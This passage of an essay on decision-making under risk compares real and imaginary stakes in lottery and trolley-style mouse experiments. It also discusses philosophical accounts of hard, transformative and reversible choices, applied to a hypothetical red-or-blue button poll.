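People became more cautious as real prizes grew, but increasing imaginary prizes made almost no difference. With the largest real prizes, 6 of 18 people chose the safe lottery whenever the risky one could have left them with just $9. In the ninth choice, this meant giving up $136 on average to avoid a 10% chance of getting only $9.

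Only 19 people played for the 50-fold prizes and 18 for the 90-fold ones. The design was also flawed, because everyone who played for both small and large cash prizes played for the small ones first, and practice might have made them more cautious. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment with the same title, tested this with 178 students in South Carolina. They estimated *r* at 0.37 for the original prizes. For prizes ten times as large, the estimate was 0.74 among students who had already played for the small ones and 0.57 among those who hadn't. Larger prizes therefore explained only a little over half of the apparent increase.

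In a reply, Holt and Laury (2005) had 168 students at the University of Virginia make the ten choices only once each. The students made an average of 5.7 safe choices with small real prizes and 6.7 with real prizes 20 times as large. With imaginary prizes, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7, respectively. The main result therefore held without any practice effect. When prizes were small, students chose nearly the same way whether the prizes were real or imaginary, which may be why later studies with modest payments often find that paying people makes little difference.

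The button poll offers nothing to win, so how people treat losses matters more here than how they treat gains. Laury and Holt found that, with imaginary money, more than half of the people who were cautious about gains took risks to avoid losses. With real money, far fewer did so, and the most common pattern was to be cautious about both.

These experiments suggest that more people would press red if their lives were really at stake than do in an online poll. But the lotteries affected only the person choosing. Someone who presses blue may be thinking mainly of other people, and real stakes could make that concern stronger too.

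### Five mice or one

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared real and imagined choices about harming others. Students at Ghent University in Belgium came one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. None of the mice actually received a shock.

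Students had to decide whether to press a button that would harm one animal to spare five. Of the 192 who faced real animals in cages, 16% didn't press it. Of another 83 who only read about the situation, 34% said they wouldn't. Facing real animals therefore made people more willing to press the button.

Before the experiment, the students also rated how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person to save several in ten imaginary dilemmas. Students whose ratings were one point higher on the five-point scale had roughly double the odds of choosing to press in the imaginary mouse dilemma. In the real one, the odds were about a third higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that imaginary dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. That conclusion is too strong, because the gap between the two results could also be due to chance.

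The ratings did predict how hard the real choice felt. Students who were more willing to sacrifice one for several in the imaginary dilemmas had fewer doubts about what they did with the mice and felt less uncomfortable. Average discomfort was 5.3 out of 7 even though most students made the same choice, so a choice can feel terrible even when people largely agree on what to do.

The students had reason to suspect a trick, and on average they were 55% sure that no mouse would get a shock. Only 12 said they were completely sure, and leaving them out didn't change the results. The researchers also tested the two groups separately, so the students in each may have differed in other ways.

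The study prompted a debate in the same journal. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that their earlier experiments had already compared real and imaginary dilemmas. Bialek (2019) rejected the idea that imaginary dilemmas reveal little about real decisions, and Bostyn and colleagues published a reply the same year.

The mouse study gives some reason to expect more blue presses if the button poll were real, since people took harm to others more seriously when it was in front of them. But the students had nothing to lose by pressing the button, whereas a blue presser risks death. Bostyn and colleagues also cite a 2012 study in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the choice was real than when they imagined it. When helping others conflicts with self-interest, real stakes may strengthen self-interest more than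 concern for others. These experiments don't show how far a real button poll would differ from the online ones, though the lotteries and the 2012 study are closer to a blue presser's situation than the mouse study is.

### Ignorance and parity

The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit argues in *Difficult Choices* (2007) that the theory of rational choice implies that no choice is difficult in principle. If the aim is to maximize some value, the only difficulty is working out which option does so.

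A choice can be hard because people don't know what will happen, but people can also be torn when they are well informed. A patient doesn't know which treatment will work, and a voter in the button poll doesn't know how many others will press blue. Better information would make both choices easier. But a diner who has eaten two dishes many times may know exactly how they taste and still not know which to order.

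The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the hardest choices are between options on a par, the relation that raised a problem for Hedden's argument about small contributions to a harm. As with the careers in music and law, a small pay rise doesn't settle such a choice. In Chang (2015), *Featured Philosopher*, a bank adds $500 a month to its job offer, but this doesn't make the job better than a career as an artist. *Hard Choices* (2017) denies that these choices are hard because of ignorance, because the options' values have no common unit, or because nobody can compare the options. In Chang's view, people who face options on a par can commit to one and so help decide what kind of person they will be.

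Many people would still be torn after the banking job's pay rises by $6,000 a year. A sceptic could plausibly explain this by saying that perhaps one job really is better and the person can't tell which. If the difference might be as much as $50,000 a year either way, another $6,000 could easily leave them unsure. This explanation is incomplete, because if the two jobs were equally good on average before the raise, the banking job is now better on average, and a person who goes by averages should take it.

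The other objection is that the options may be incomparable. Chang answers with the chaining argument in *The Possibility of Parity*. It isn't clear whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but both were clearly more creative than some dreadful painter. We can imagine a long series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, that leads from the dreadful one to Michelangelo. Mozart is comparable with the dreadful painter. If a small improvement in one of two comparable artists can never make them incomparable, Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo. And if he was not more, less or equally creative, the two must be on a par.

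In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this looks like another sorites. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, the argument is no more trustworthy than the argument about removing grains from a heap. If it is precise, the argument either assumes what it is meant to prove or won't persuade anyone who doubts it. Boot rejects the premise about small improvements outright, and also argues that parity would leave people with the same practical problem as incomparability, because they couldn't use reason to decide which option to choose.

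Even without settling that dispute, a chooser can test whether more facts would help by imagining a slightly better option. Suppose a voter is torn about pressing blue when it would save one stranger on average at a 50% risk of their own death. If they would still be torn when it saved 1.1 strangers at the same risk, a better forecast of the vote may not help much, because their trouble is deciding how much to risk for other people.

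### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices are hard because they change what the chooser cares about. Ullmann-Margalit (2006) suggests in *Big Decisions* that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for ordinary objects but not for very small or very large ones. Big decisions, such as whether to have a child or emigrate, change the person who makes them and are hard or impossible to undo.

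Someone who doesn't much want children may come to love being a parent. In a blog post about such choices, Oxford University Press (2021) asks whether that person should go by their current values, the values they would have later, or some compromise. The table gives an imaginary example.

| | Value by the person's present standards | Value by the standards they would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
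| **Stay childless** | 60 | 40 |
| **Have a child** | 30 | 80 |

Staying childless is better by the person's present standards, but having a child is better by a parent's. If the two sets of standards count equally, having a child scores 55 on average and staying childless 50. Having a child is better whenever the parent's standards get more than 43% of the weight. Expected-utility theory has no rule for choosing that weight or for putting the two sets of values on one scale. Multiplying all four numbers by ten would leave the required weight unchanged, but doubling only the parent's values would lower it to 27%.

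Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that such cases pose no special problem for the usual theories of rational choice, because a person can already have views about which future selves they would like to become and can count a change of values among the consequences. This reply seems right for a person who has such views, but many people considering parenthood don't know whether to welcome the change. Chang is more interested in choices that change people through the act of choosing, as when someone commits to one of two options on a par.

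The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a different problem. People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that this can't be a rational way to decide:

1. People can't know what having their own child is like until they have one.
2. So someone who has never had a child can't work out how good it would be for them by imagining it.
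3. A choice based on that kind of guess is not rational, whether the person has a child or stays childless.

The argument doesn't rule out choosing for other reasons, such as wanting to pass on a family farm. It has started a large debate, which Villiger reviews.

*Expecting the Unexpected* objects most directly, arguing that new experiences resemble familiar ones closely enough to give people partial knowledge. Someone who has looked after a baby for a week knows something about broken sleep and tenderness. That may be enough to assign rough probabilities to how good parenthood would be, which is all expected-utility theory requires.

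This is a good answer to the claim that the choice can't be rational, but it doesn't make the choice easy. The person's estimate of life as a parent may range from wonderful to miserable, and neither waiting nor research will narrow it much. They can learn the rest only by having a child, and by then they can't go back to being someone who never had one.

### Being able to change one's mind

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, found that being able to reverse a choice can make people less happy with what they chose. They taught Harvard students to develop photographs, let each make two prints, and then had them give one away. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, while others had to make a final choice.

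Students whose choice was final came to like their print more, compared with the one they gave up, than students who could still swap. Only one student swapped, and the researchers left that student out of the analysis. Another group predicted their own feelings and expected no difference between the two arrangements. The difference in liking remained after the swap deadline, though the evidence for it was slightly weaker.

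The photography study included only 25 students who reported their actual feelings. They also knew before choosing whether they could swap, so the ones who couldn't may have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home. They learned only after choosing whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it 0.7 places higher on average than before, while the others had hardly changed their rankings.

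The researchers then described the poster study to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66% preferred the version that allowed exchanges, which had left participants less satisfied.

Each of these experiments was small, and the poster result was barely statistically significant. But the review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016) reports that later research also found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes a study of maximizers, people who try to find the best possible option. Most preferred a reversible choice, but some of the most extreme preferred a final one because it relieved their anxiety about deciding.

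People can be more satisfied with a choice without having chosen better. A student who can't return a poster may learn to love it, but this is little help to someone who has had the wrong medical treatment. Gilbert and Ebert accept that keeping a choice open can be wise when people know little about the options and might make a dreadful mistake.

Mistakes do less harm when they can be undone, so people can spend less time and money on a reversible decision. The farmer, for example, had less reason to pay for a test when the soil was cheap to repair. But cheap repairs didn't make the treatment any more likely to work, and being able to switch doesn't show which option is better.

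When only one option is reversible, its option value is a reason to choose it. Someone who leaves a room because of a fire alarm can go back in if there is no fire, but someone who stays may lose the chance to leave. An irreversible option can still be the better choice if its benefits are large enough. For example, a vaccine can't be removed from the body, but it can be worth taking because it prevents a deadly disease.

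In the dollar version of the button poll, a voter could reasonably press a button after a few seconds' thought, since the worst result is a small debt that other people could repay. With lives at stake, it would be worth spending months to find out how others will vote. But a voter alone in a room can't do that research, and thinking longer may only make them more anxious about the same guess.
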